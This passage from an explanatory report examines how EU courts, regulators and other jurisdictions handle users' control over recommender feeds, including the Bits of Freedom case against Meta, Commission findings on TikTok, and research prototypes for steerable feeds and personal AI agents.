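The Dutch change also provides a natural experiment. Researchers could compare how the share of users on the chronological feed changed after January in the Netherlands and in Belgium, where the court's order doesn't apply. A rise only in the Netherlands would suggest that the old design had kept people from switching. But some Dutch users might have switched because they had just learned of the option from coverage of the court case. About 4% of users still had the old interface in March, according to Fabbri, and comparing them with other Dutch users would largely remove the effect of the publicity. Meta said it had kept them on the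 old version because of bugs, though, so their phones or habits may have differed from those of other users.

Australia may soon try something close to the third row of the table. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) describes a draft law that would make platforms notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said people who are happy with their algorithm can keep it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*). Most experts would have preferred the non-algorithmic feed as the default, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026).

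A notification would tell people about the option and remove most of the effort of choosing it. If few Australians then left the personalised feed, Mosseri's explanation would look much stronger. That evidence would be weaker if people could dismiss the notification, because many would then stay on the personalised feed by default. It would also be weaker if platforms wrote the text themselves, because they could warn of everything users would lose by switching. Sending the notification in waves, to randomly chosen users, would let researchers compare people who had received it with people still waiting.

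## Court rulings and regulators' findings

Bits of Freedom won a court order requiring Meta to make the change that made a Dutch natural experiment possible. Unlike a survey or experiment, a court can decide what a platform owes its users and penalise it for failing to provide it. Court rulings are less useful as a source of facts about users, because judges work from what the parties submit.

### How the case reached the court

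In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and its partners complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook and Instagram. At the same time, the group demanded that Meta respect users' choice of a chronological feed and chronological comments under posts. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, reports that Meta refused and that talks failed. In September, Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the District Court of Amsterdam.

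Bits of Freedom chose summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure in which a judge can give a provisional order on an urgent matter. The case was urgent because of the parliamentary elections in October. Bits of Freedom repeated its objections that the option for a non-profiled feed was hard to find and that the user's choice was automatically reset, which it said also happened when users moved to another section of the app. It added that Meta penalised people who chose the non-profiled feed by giving them a different interface without essential functions.

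### Why a choice has to last

The court ruled on 2 October 2025. It reasoned that because users must act deliberately to select the non-profiled feed, undoing that selection should also take a deliberate act. A user who chooses "Following" on Instagram and then opens Reels, the short-video section, has not asked for the profiled feed back. The judges therefore found it implausible that moving around the app was "a deliberate choice to undo that selection". They also considered that making people choose again every time they open the app was incompatible with the wording of Article 27(3) of the DSA, which gives users the right to select and modify their preferred option.

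The judges also ruled that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy, contrary to Article 25. Golunova reports this as a finding that the automatic reset was a dark pattern. Both points reflected a constitutional concern, because the judges considered the freedom to choose a recommender system fundamental to the freedom to gather information, especially before an election.

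The argument from the wording does not depend on choice fatigue, which is a claim about how people behave. A court can infer choice fatigue from a design, but only usage figures or an experiment could establish how many Dutch users had given up on the chronological feed because of it.

The court ordered Meta to keep users' choice when they move between sections or close and reopen the app. It also wanted the option to be directly and easily accessible where it was not, including in the Reels sections of both services and on Facebook's home page. Fabbri describes this part as an order and Golunova as a recommendation. The judges cited Meta's own comment sections, where users could tap "For you" or "Latest", as a model of an accessible switch. Meta had two weeks to comply and faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The ruling covered only users in the Netherlands.

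### Meta's arguments

Meta asked for any measures to lapse after the elections, when the matter would no longer be urgent. It also said it couldn't comply within two weeks, because the order required radical changes that would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri finds these arguments inconsistent and takes them as a sign that Meta never intended to comply. That may be too harsh, since lawyers routinely offer a court several fallback positions. But the elections were less than a month away, so if the judges had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired long before Meta had to change anything.

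Meta had said it needed at least six months to make the changes. It got an extension to 31 December and released the new interface on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. But a small group of users still had the old version in mid-March, more than five months after the ruling, so Meta's estimate was less exaggerated than the January release suggested.

Meta's third argument was that the European Commission and regulators at European level should decide the issue, not courts in individual countries. The practical worry is that if judges in 27 countries each designed their own switch, a company would have to maintain 27 versions of an app. Fabbri considers the argument legally unsound because private lawsuits are one way the DSA is meant to take effect. He also notes that the Commission has never published an official interpretation of Article 27(3), so there was no European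 standard for the Dutch judges to contradict.

### An appeal about procedure

Meta appealed in January 2026. According to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), a guest article by Bits of Freedom, which won the case, Meta withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the hearing. It still disputed procedural points, mainly whether the case was urgent and whether the deadline had been too short. In March, the Court of Appeal ruled for Bits of Freedom on both. It found the claim was still urgent because Meta's unlawful conduct was continuing.

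The appeal judges also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, saying the old maximum was too weak an incentive. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the €5 million limit after 50 days and could then have kept the old design at no further cost.

Bits of Freedom has won twice against Meta, but the appeal ruling adds little to the first on what the DSA means. Because Meta had dropped its objections, the appeal judges didn't need to decide whether Article 27(3) requires a user's choice of feed to persist. That reading still rests on one provisional judgment by a district court.

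In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reassess the facts. The case was still pending in late August, and the group and Meta were still arguing about whether Meta had carried out every order on time. Fabbri thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could set a significant precedent across the EU, and that a ruling for Meta might return Dutch users to the version everyone else has. If the Supreme Court deals only with procedure, the precedent would mostly concern whether campaigners can use fast national proceedings to enforce the DSA. That would still matter to groups in other countries, because regulators' investigations often take years.

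### The missing functions

Fabbri writes that the court agreed with Bits of Freedom's arguments, but the orders he quotes deal only with access and persistence. They don't require Meta to give the chronological feed the same functions as the profiled feed. A user who relies on a button that appears only in the profiled feed can now keep the chronological feed for as long as she likes, but has to leave it every time she needs the button.

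The same problem arises on YouTube, where people who opt out lose their viewing history. A court could deal with this under Article 25, because taking away useful functions impairs a free choice. The platform would probably answer that Article 38 requires a non-profiled option but sets no standard for its quality, and that some functions can't work without personal data. A judge would have to assess each function separately, since a list of watched videos can work without profiling but a list of posts a user "might like" can't, at least not in the same form. That would be slow for summary proceedings.

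The orders also left the profiled feed as the default and did not apply outside the Netherlands.

### Amazon's attack on Article 38

Amazon challenged the duty to offer a non-profiled option, set out in Article 38 of the DSA, whereas Meta had disputed how quickly it had to comply with the DSA and which court could order it to do so. After the Commission designated Amazon's online shop as a very large online platform in April 2023, the company asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the designation. Failing that, it asked to be exempted from Article 38 and from the duty to keep a public archive of its adverts.

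Amazon argued that shops do not create the kind of risks to society that justify special duties for the largest platforms, and that these duties violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and freedom of expression. On 19 November 2025, the General Court dismissed the whole action (Case T-367/23). It accepted that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, and that a non-profiled option might restrict how a shop presents its products, which is a form of commercial expression. But it held that consumer protection and the prevention of systemic risks justified the interference, and that lawmakers were entitled to treat very large marketplaces as a source of such risks, for example through the sale of illegal goods. Amazon said it would appeal to the Court of Justice.

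The interference is fairly mild, which helps explain the outcome. Article 38 lets Amazon keep personalised recommendations as the default and requires it only to add an alternative. A law that banned profiling for everyone, or switched it off by default, would restrict the company more and need a stronger justification. The judgment left open how useful the alternative has to be. Ranking products by overall sales would avoid profiling but might not be much help to a customer looking for size 46 shoes.

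### What data protection law adds

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, reads the GDPR as requiring more of platforms than Article 38 of the DSA does. Under its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, platforms should present the profiled and non-profiled options equally, avoid nudging people towards the profiled one and honour their choice. While the non-profiled option is on, platforms should not continue to collect and process personal data to profile the user.

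If Ruth switched to a non-profiled feed for a month and watched several videos about divorce, a platform that followed the guidelines could not use them to personalise her feed when she switched back. It could still have her older fitness history, because a platform can stop adding to a profile without deleting it, so Ruth might well find the feed just as she left it.

The summary of the 2025 draft included equal presentation, the rule against nudging and the end of profiling, but not the duty to honour users' choices. The EDPB says in its public consultation report that it took up the question after feedback from the European Board for Digital Services, where the national DSA regulators meet. The added text addresses whether the largest platforms should keep to a non-profiled choice until the user actively changes it. The Amsterdam court had already concluded from the wording of the DSA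 that they should.

Meta objected to the draft, arguing that neither the DSA nor the GDPR requires platforms to present the options equally or to stop all profiling while the non-profiled option is on. Its argument is consistent with the text of Article 38 of the DSA, which requires only that the option exist. The case for ending profiling is stronger under the GDPR, because a company needs a reason to process personal data, and personalising recommendations is a poor reason once the user has turned personalisation off.

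According to its consultation report, the board clarified that platforms should not profile people "for the purpose of recommendations" while they use the non-profiled version. A platform might therefore argue that it can still record what people view in order to select adverts, if it has a separate legal basis for doing so. Someone who opts out to avoid being watched could then still have her viewing recorded.

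The guidelines describe how the authorities interpret the law, and a court can disagree. Companies and business associations made 18 of the 33 contributions to the consultation, and some of them wanted the board to say more about the benefits of profiling. The board did add that not all recommender systems pose risks.

### What the Commission has found so far

Bits of Freedom asked for a better way to opt out of the profiled feed, whereas the Commission's investigations of TikTok and Meta concern the feed itself. The investigations rely mainly on two other parts of the DSA. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create for society, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. A platform could offer a perfect opt-out and still violate these articles if the feed most people use is harmful.

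So far, the Commission has issued only preliminary findings on these points. Preliminary findings set out what investigators believe a company has done wrong. The company may examine the file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. The Commission may then adopt a non-compliance decision, with a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. It can also accept binding commitments, as it did in December 2025 to close the advertising part of its TikTok investigation.

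In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission believes TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. It judged the app's time management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and its parental controls ineffective because parents need time and skill to set them up (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*). It wanted TikTok to disable key features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were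 "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that the company would challenge them by every available means.

The Commission's July 2026 findings on Facebook and Instagram also concern addictive design. Fabbri reports that the Commission faulted Meta for not adequately assessing the risks to users' wellbeing. It said that features such as highly personalised recommendations feed the urge to keep scrolling and put the brain into "autopilot mode", contributing to compulsive use. The Commission suspects Meta's feeds of being what Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreish", which session lengths alone can't establish.

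The third set of findings against TikTok in 2026, after another in July about minors, is the most directly relevant to user control. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November, describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of one type of content the more a user interacts with it, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. According to Isola, the Commission considers both the risk assessment and the countermeasures inadequate, and its view has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

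The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to people's explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations and make its controls easier to reach (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control".

### How strong the case against TikTok's feed is

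Officials told reporters that they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, writes that the officials deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. The alleged harm comes from repetition, so deleting individual videos would not remove it. This also makes the harm harder to prove, since the same run of diet videos may not harm every viewer.

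According to Martin, the Commission found that TikTok's methods for varying the feed do not work, that refreshing it helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the press release's explanation that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' choice to see less of something.

Kaplan and colleagues' tests partly support the Commission's claim, since rejected topics sometimes came back when an account started watching them again. One would expect this if viewing time outweighs an earlier press. But the Commission's claim is broader, and could mean that topics return even when users do nothing to bring them back. Officials are keeping their test methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them. That is understandable, but for now outsiders can't check whether the Commission or TikTok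 is right.

TikTok may hold better evidence. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal review, cited by Martin, the company made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of users. US senators have demanded answers because the group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. If TikTok assigned users to the group at random, comparing them with everyone else would show how well the changes worked.

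Dropping viewing time would be a large change for an app that learns mostly from implicit signals. Ruth's pause on her first workout clip would not have counted, and her feed would have adapted only once she liked something, followed someone or chose a topic. Most people seldom press anything, so their feeds would adapt slowly and might stay close to a list of popular videos for weeks. The effect would also depend on how "viewing time" was defined. If the term didn't cover quick swipes or whether a video was watched to the end, TikTok could keep almost the same information under another name.

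### Three ways to write the rule

The EU gives adults a profiled feed and lets them ask for another. China and two American states have written the rule differently.

| Model | Who has to act | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: an option on request | The user, to leave profiling | Users of very large platforms | In force; General Court upheld it in 2025 |
| China: a right to switch off | The user, to leave profiling | Users of recommendation services of any size | In force since March 2022 |
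| New York and California: a non-profiled default for minors | A parent, to allow profiling | Users under 18 | Both laws signed in 2024; rules and lawsuits followed |

China's Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 17 requires providers to offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation. When a user switches it off, the provider must stop it immediately. Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags that describe their characteristics, which is why Douyin has editable tags. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users no equivalent right over tags. For a user who only wants to stop seeing fitness content, deleting a tag would be more useful than an off switch, because she could remove "fitness" and keep the rest of her feed.

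On paper, the Chinese rule gives users finer control than Article 38 and reaches smaller companies. But it also obliges providers to promote "mainstream values", and users can't opt out of that even if they remove their own profiles from the ranking. The fines are small, at no more than 100,000 yuan (about €12,000), although Chinese regulators can put pressure on companies in other ways.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, prohibits platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent. The term covers feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user or the user's device. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. The state's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the ban takes effect 180 days after she issues the final rules.

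California passed a similar law, SB 976, in September 2024. As passed, the law initially applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, companies must reasonably establish that a user is an adult before giving them a personalised feed without a parent's consent.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the Californian law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the restriction on feeds stand for the time being but blocked a separate rule on hiding like counts. The court reasoned that whether a personalised feed counts as speech depends on how its algorithm works, so NetChoice could not challenge the rule for all feeds at once. Google, Meta and TikTok then filed their own lawsuits.

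The more a feed expresses a platform's own editorial judgement, the stronger its claim to constitutional protection. Yet platforms often tell users that the feed reflects what they enjoy. TikTok's description of how its feed works emphasises users' own behaviour, which would do little to support such a claim in court.

The American default also does the most for people who never open the settings, whom the other two models help least. But it requires platforms to find out who is under 18, which they can't do without checking adults as well. The EDPB warns against age checks that allow a platform to identify its users unambiguously, and against permanently storing their age on the basis of the DSA alone. It is also unclear whose control the American laws protect. A 17-year-old who has thought about it and wants a personalised feed needs a parent's permission, and a 12-year-old who would rather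 not have one can be given one if a parent agrees.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a consumer law that would extend some of these duties to adults and to companies outside the DSA. When the proposal appeared, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had taken a position. If they adopt it, companies will have 12 months from its entry into force to comply. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired that rule.

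Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act borrows the DSA's wording against deceptive and manipulative interfaces. It would apply to every trader with an online interface and close the gap the DSA left for practices covered by older consumer law, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements widespread across the EU. A blacklist would ban ten practices outright, including deliberately complicated ways to refuse and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. YouTube's permanent prompt to turn history back on might count as such an attempt.

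An automatic reset like Meta's could fall under the general ban. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". This matters because consumer law is concerned with economic decisions, and choosing a free feed doesn't look like one. A company that puts people back on a feed designed to keep them watching arguably distorts their decision to continue using the service. The proposal also prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its chapter on digital fairness.

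Article 17 deals with features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for using an app every day. Companies would largely have to let users turn these features off. This would apply to services that the DSA's platform rules don't cover, such as Netflix.

The Commission considered having addictive design features off by default for everyone. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at EDRi, reports that it rejected the idea partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. She fears that companies will make the controls so tiresome that people blame the law, as with cookie banners. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and respondents chose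 to take part, so it is weak evidence of what consumers in general want.

The evidence on defaults supports her side better. In the Netflix experiment, turning off autoplay cut viewing by 21 minutes a day. If one viewer in ten used an off switch and watched 21 minutes less, average viewing would fall by about two minutes a day. If autoplay were off by default and seven in ten left it off, the average would fall by about 15 minutes. Both proportions are invented, and people who seek out a switch may benefit more than others, but the gap would remain large under most plausible figures. However, the participants' own doubts about losing autoplay lend some support to the Commission's concern about consumers' experience.

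Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that a company might use its off switch as a legal defence. She wants lawmakers to make clear that if a feature is manipulative enough to violate the general ban, it should not be excused because users could have turned it off. This matters most for people who would need the switch when they are at their weakest. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising protects only minors and particularly sensitive kinds of data. If a company noticed that a user was feeling low and showed them an advert for a weight-loss plan that evening, the user would have to find out that this had happened and then rely on the general rules against unfair practices.

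## Trials of feeds that users steer or choose themselves

An off switch for autoplay, like the DSA's non-profiled option, acts on a whole feature. Ruth can't use either to ask for her cooking clips back while keeping a few workouts. Newer designs would let her do that, or let her choose someone other than the platform to rank her feed. Meta already offers one such design on Instagram and Facebook, and researchers have tried others on small groups of volunteers.

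### Instructions in the user's own words

Meta began testing its version, "Your Algorithm", on Instagram in October 2025 and then opened it to all users in the United States, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* (2025). An icon in the corner of Reels opens a panel where people can remove interests, add new ones and see sample videos for each topic.

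*Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 Facebook began letting people type what they want to see in their main feed and Reels into a chatbot prompt. A user can write, for example, that she wants no more videos that make her feel bad about her body. When someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post.

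A language model has to turn a user's sentence into something that the ranking software can apply to a vast number of videos, some of them wrongly labelled. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" as a topic. Soon afterwards, the first clip in Reels was labelled "snowboarding" but showed freestyle skiing. When the reporter asked for fewer ads, the app returned an error. Users can steer the feed only within limits set by Meta, which makes its money from adverts.

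Meta discloses little about how much weight it gives users' instructions. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, reports that Meta says recommendations can change within the same session but that it combines instructions with existing signals. Those signals include what people watch, and Meta's announcement gives no formula for combining them with instructions, according to Postoria's marketing guide, *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026). Meta's *User Control* describes the company's controls as helping people "inform" their experience, a weaker word than "decide". Facebook said that an earlier control, "Show more", raised a post's ranking score only temporarily, according to Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed*.

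### Asking for less while watching more

Suppose Ruth asks for less fitness on Monday, then watches three workouts to the end on Tuesday. Nobody outside Meta can calculate what happens next, but Fabbri has published the formulas behind a short-video system that he and his colleagues built for research. Their system gives each user a score for every topic. If she dislikes a topic, the system halves its score. If she watches at least three-quarters of a video without rating it, the system updates each score as follows:

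new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × the video's score for that topic

It then rescales the scores. The table assumes that the scores always add up to 100%, that fitness starts at 40%, that the workout videos are only about fitness, and that Ruth skips all other videos.

| Ruth's action | Fitness as a share of her profile |
|---|---|
| None yet | 40% |
| Dislikes the topic | 25% |
| Watches one workout to the end | 33% |
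| Watches a second | 39% |
| Watches a third | 45% |

Watching three workouts more than cancels her instruction. If she had pressed "dislike" after finishing the first workout, the system would have counted the dislike and ignored the viewing, and fitness would have dropped from 25% to about 4%. The system therefore ranks an explicit signal above watch time on the same video, but lets watch time on the next few videos override an instruction about a whole topic.

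A stricter system would treat "less fitness" as a binding rule. According to Guo and colleagues, Meta already has such a rule for rejected interests. Meta might apply it to topics that people remove from the list, but treat the requests they type as only one factor among others. Ruth can't tell from the company's statements how it handles her request. Even a strict exclusion would have gaps, because her viewing could still count towards related topics. If she finished a few clips about running shoes and protein recipes, the system could exclude fitness and still give her a feed that felt much the same.

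Trattner would give each user request a clear scope and duration. He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a friend's suspected illness and keeps seeing the subject after the friend gets good news. That person might want less of it, none for a month, or none until further notice. In his view, a pause or removal should last for its stated time even if the person reads a related article. A softer "show less" may keep adapting, as long as the app makes this clear. He notes that the European Commission's voluntary guidelines on protecting minors already recommend feedback controls with lasting effects.

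A good argument for his position is that mistakes are easier to fix with a firm exclusion. Ruth only has to lift it once if it outlasts her wish for it, whereas she has to keep repeating herself if a soft one fades while she still wants it. A promise with an end date is also easier to test, since a researcher can run a simulated account and see whether the topic comes back early.

### A working prototype with three levels of control

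Fabbri and his colleagues wanted to show what detailed control could look like under the DSA. They collected 206,743 short videos from YouTube, filtered them down to 39,296, and sorted those into 220 topics using their titles, descriptions and tags.

At the lowest level of control, users rate a video or a topic and give reasons. At the middle level, they open a profile page where a pie chart shows their ten strongest topics, and they move sliders to change the proportions. At the highest level, they adjust the ranking method itself by choosing how many of every ten recommended videos come from a personalised algorithm and how many from one based on popularity. Another slider sets how closely the personalised videos keep to familiar topics.

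If Ruth asked for six personalised videos and four popular ones, and set the slider to 0.8, she would get five videos on her favourite topics, one on something else and four popular videos. This applies Reviglio and Fabbri's proposal that users should choose what share of their feed is personalised.

The system also chooses popular videos in an unusual way. It picks a topic at random, shows its most-viewed video, and doesn't return to that topic until it has been through the others. If it draws on all 220 topics, Ruth would see 55 rounds of four popular videos before a topic repeated. A plain chart of the most-watched videos could show her football every day. So the lack of variety in non-personalised feeds is partly a design choice.

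In a small preliminary study, participants used the system and then answered questions on six topics, including perceived control, mental effort and satisfaction. Fabbri found that having the controls was associated with feeling empowered and feeling able to recognise how recommendations steer attention. Participants could see a real recommender respond to them, so their answers carry some weight. But they brought no viewing history, so the study can't show whether the sliders would correct a feed that had moved away from what a user wanted over six months.

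### A mock-up that nobody could really steer

In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to try a clickable imitation of TikTok with no recommender behind it. Twelve were students and seven worked in technology, research or design, and their average age was 28. In 75-minute video calls, they explored the new settings while thinking aloud, then named the setting they would choose if they could keep only one.

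Two features got seven votes each. "Adventure" is a slider that mixes random videos into the personalised feed, in any proportion up to 100%. "Personal Modes" saves sets of preferences, so a user can switch between, say, a focused feed for work and a gentler one for the evening. Other features let people choose how much weight the system gives to their searches, friends or demographic details, and whether it relies on recent or older behaviour. Participants liked being able to limit the effect of old behaviour, partly because doing so could correct the system when it gave too much weight to an occasional click.

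They rated current recommender systems before the session and the mock-up during it, on a five-point scale.

| Rating | Current systems | Mock-up |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2.95 | 4.63 |
| Control | 2.77 | 4.51 |

The test statistics imply that all 19 participants rated the mock-up higher for transparency, and that 18 rated it higher for control while one saw no difference. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because participants were comparing their memories of real apps, including the disappointments, with a design that had never failed to work as promised. The researchers had also explained every feature to them, which apps do not do for their users.

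The ratings therefore measure how much control people expect such settings to give them. Some participants said that just knowing the options existed increased their trust, even if they never used them or were unsure what the options did. A platform could exploit this by adding sliders that barely affect the feed. But one participant in Wu and colleagues' study warned that users would become more frustrated if a platform promised control and didn't deliver it.

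### Feeds made by outsiders

All these controls rely on the platform to carry out the user's wishes. Middleware moves the ranking outside the platform, and the social network Bluesky includes this as a standard feature of its app. Anyone can write a program that selects posts from Bluesky's public stream. When a user opens that custom feed, Bluesky gets an ordered list of post references from the program, then fetches and displays the posts. Users can pin several feeds to the top of the app, where they stay.

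A custom feed might show only posts about birds. Another might favour followed accounts that rarely post, so that a friend's weekly post doesn't get buried, as it can in a chronological feed. The programs behind these feeds work mainly from public information such as posts, follows and likes, so they can't easily infer a user's interests from one long pause on a post and would struggle to match TikTok at guessing what a new user will watch.

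Most people will never write a feed, so they choose among other people's rankings. They are still delegating, but more deliberately than if they accepted a default, and a dissatisfied user can switch feeds without losing her connections to friends. However, the person who runs the feed can change its rules suddenly.

The number of custom feeds available is a poor measure of their success, because many could have few readers. It would be better to compare how much time people spend in custom feeds and in Bluesky's own, and to ask them which they value more. Even if custom feeds proved popular, the result might not apply to Instagram, because people who join a small network with an open design may care more than most about choosing their feeds.

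The 2024 re-ranking experiment on X, a closed platform, showed that outside software can reorder a feed and that the new order can matter, though participants did not choose it.

Ad blockers give a longer record of what happens when software works for users against the wishes of a site's owner. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, cite an estimate that the ad blocker Adblock Plus had about 100 million users by the late 2010s. Many blockers relied on EasyList, a public list of filtering rules that volunteers maintained and anyone could copy and change. About 90% of its rules for blocking content went unused in typical browsing, and wrongly blocked items could stay blocked for weeks or months. Volunteers who filtered posts would have a harder job, because people agree more readily on what counts as an advert than on what is worth reading.

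### Agents that use data from several platforms

An AI agent could act as a personal filter across many services. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* on the grounds that each platform has data on only part of a person's life. Amazon may know that a customer bought a laptop, but not whether it was for work or a present. The customer knows, and she can download her records from several companies and give them to an agent. European data protection law entitles her to copies of her data in a form that software can read.

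The researchers tried this with 15 people, who downloaded their records from Amazon, Google and X. In the first test, an agent used a year of someone's activity to rank a list of products. The list contained what the person bought in the following three months and 40 similar products as decoys. In the second, the agent searched YouTube and recommended videos, half of them close to the person's known interests and half more speculative. Participants watched the videos without knowing which version of the agent had chosen them, and said whether they would want to watch each one.

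| Measure | Agent with one platform's data | Agent with data from several |
|---|---|---|
| At least one real purchase in the top five | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| Share of real purchases in the top five | 60.1% | 63.9% |
| Videos close to known interests that people wanted | 61.5% | 64.6% |
| Speculative videos that people wanted | 45.3% | 58.3% |

The shopping gains are small. The top row also makes both versions look better than they are, because a random ranking would score fairly well too. For someone who bought ten products in the three months, a random ranking would place at least one of them in the top five 69% of the time. The paper reports that the improvements are statistically significant, but the 351 shopping tests came from only 15 people, so they provide less independent evidence than 351 tests of different people would.

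The more interesting gain was on speculative videos. People wanted about six in ten of them with the extra data, compared with four or five in ten without it. Ruth's recipe searches could show an agent that she still cooks, even if her video history is now full of workouts.

Both columns show the same kind of agent with different amounts of data. Neither test compared the agent with Amazon's or YouTube's own recommender, which can also draw on the behaviour of millions of other customers. Wang and colleagues accept that an individual's records complement this information rather than replace it. Their results show that an agent performs better with more data about its user, but they don't yet show that people would be better off switching to one from the platform's ranking.

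An agent can predict its user's purchases accurately without giving her control, since a perfect predictor would also predict the purchases she regrets. Its main advantage for control is that she can tell it about those regrets and ask it to rank accordingly. It would then have to choose between following her latest request, her earlier commitments or its own estimate of what is good for her. If Ruth tells it on Monday to keep workouts away and asks for one on Thursday night, it needs a rule for whether Monday's instruction still applies. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a question about autonomy and paternalism as well as a technical one.

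### Whether steering asks too much

People seldom use the controls they already have, so they may not want more. Six of the people who tried Wu and colleagues' mock-up thought users might avoid its modes if they were hard to find or took too long to learn. Five disliked scheduling random content for set hours because people don't open apps on a schedule. An agent that needs data from several companies requires even more effort from users, since each company has its own export process and file formats.

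Designers can reduce the effort. Seven participants preferred ready-made modes to building their own, and seven suggested a simple version with advanced settings behind it. Fabbri cites research on music recommenders which found that several levels of control did not significantly increase mental effort. Letting users make requests in plain language also helps. Trattner points out that asking for a local newspaper with fewer disaster videos is easier than setting this up in a menu. Wang and colleagues expect exporting data to become as effortless as syncing photos between devices, which once required a cable.

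These replies are convincing for people who want to steer their feeds but find it tiresome. They don't help people who never think about their feeds, and Trattner concedes that better controls can't replace safe defaults for them. Five of the 19 participants in the mock-up study also said that designers and regulators should bear the responsibility.

### What a precise instruction gives away

If a woman skips a video about miscarriage, her reason is unclear, but if she writes that she can't bear to see any more of them, she tells the company something intimate. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its generative AI features to personalise both content and adverts. If that policy also covers what people type into Facebook's new prompt, which came a year after the announcement, a request to avoid a subject could help advertisers reach the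 person who made it.

Meta adds instructions to the behavioural signals it already uses, so users disclose more while Meta watches them as closely as before. Instructions might still reduce the need for surveillance, because a platform has less reason to record every pause if people have told it what they want. The objection to this extra disclosure would be much weaker if a company used instructions only for ranking and let people delete them.

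More control can also distract people from what companies do with their data. One participant told Wu and colleagues that with so many settings, she thought less about companies selling her data and more about adjusting her feed. Others felt uneasy when the study's mock-up showed them a diary of how their actions had changed their recommendations, though one said he would "rather not be in the dark".

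### Who sees the data and who pays

A third party that ranks a user's feed gains access to private information. For example, the operator of a custom feed for people going through a divorce may learn which accounts open it. On a closed network, middleware would also need access to posts by the user's friends, who never agreed to share them with another company.

Running the software on the user's own device avoids much of this privacy risk. In Wang and colleagues' study, the raw records stayed on participants' computers, and software removed or obscured sensitive details before the language model processed the records. A long search history can still identify someone without naming them. The researchers accept that a cloud provider could gain a fuller picture of a person than any platform has. They call this temporary and expect models to run on ordinary devices, which would also remove the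 charge for each query.

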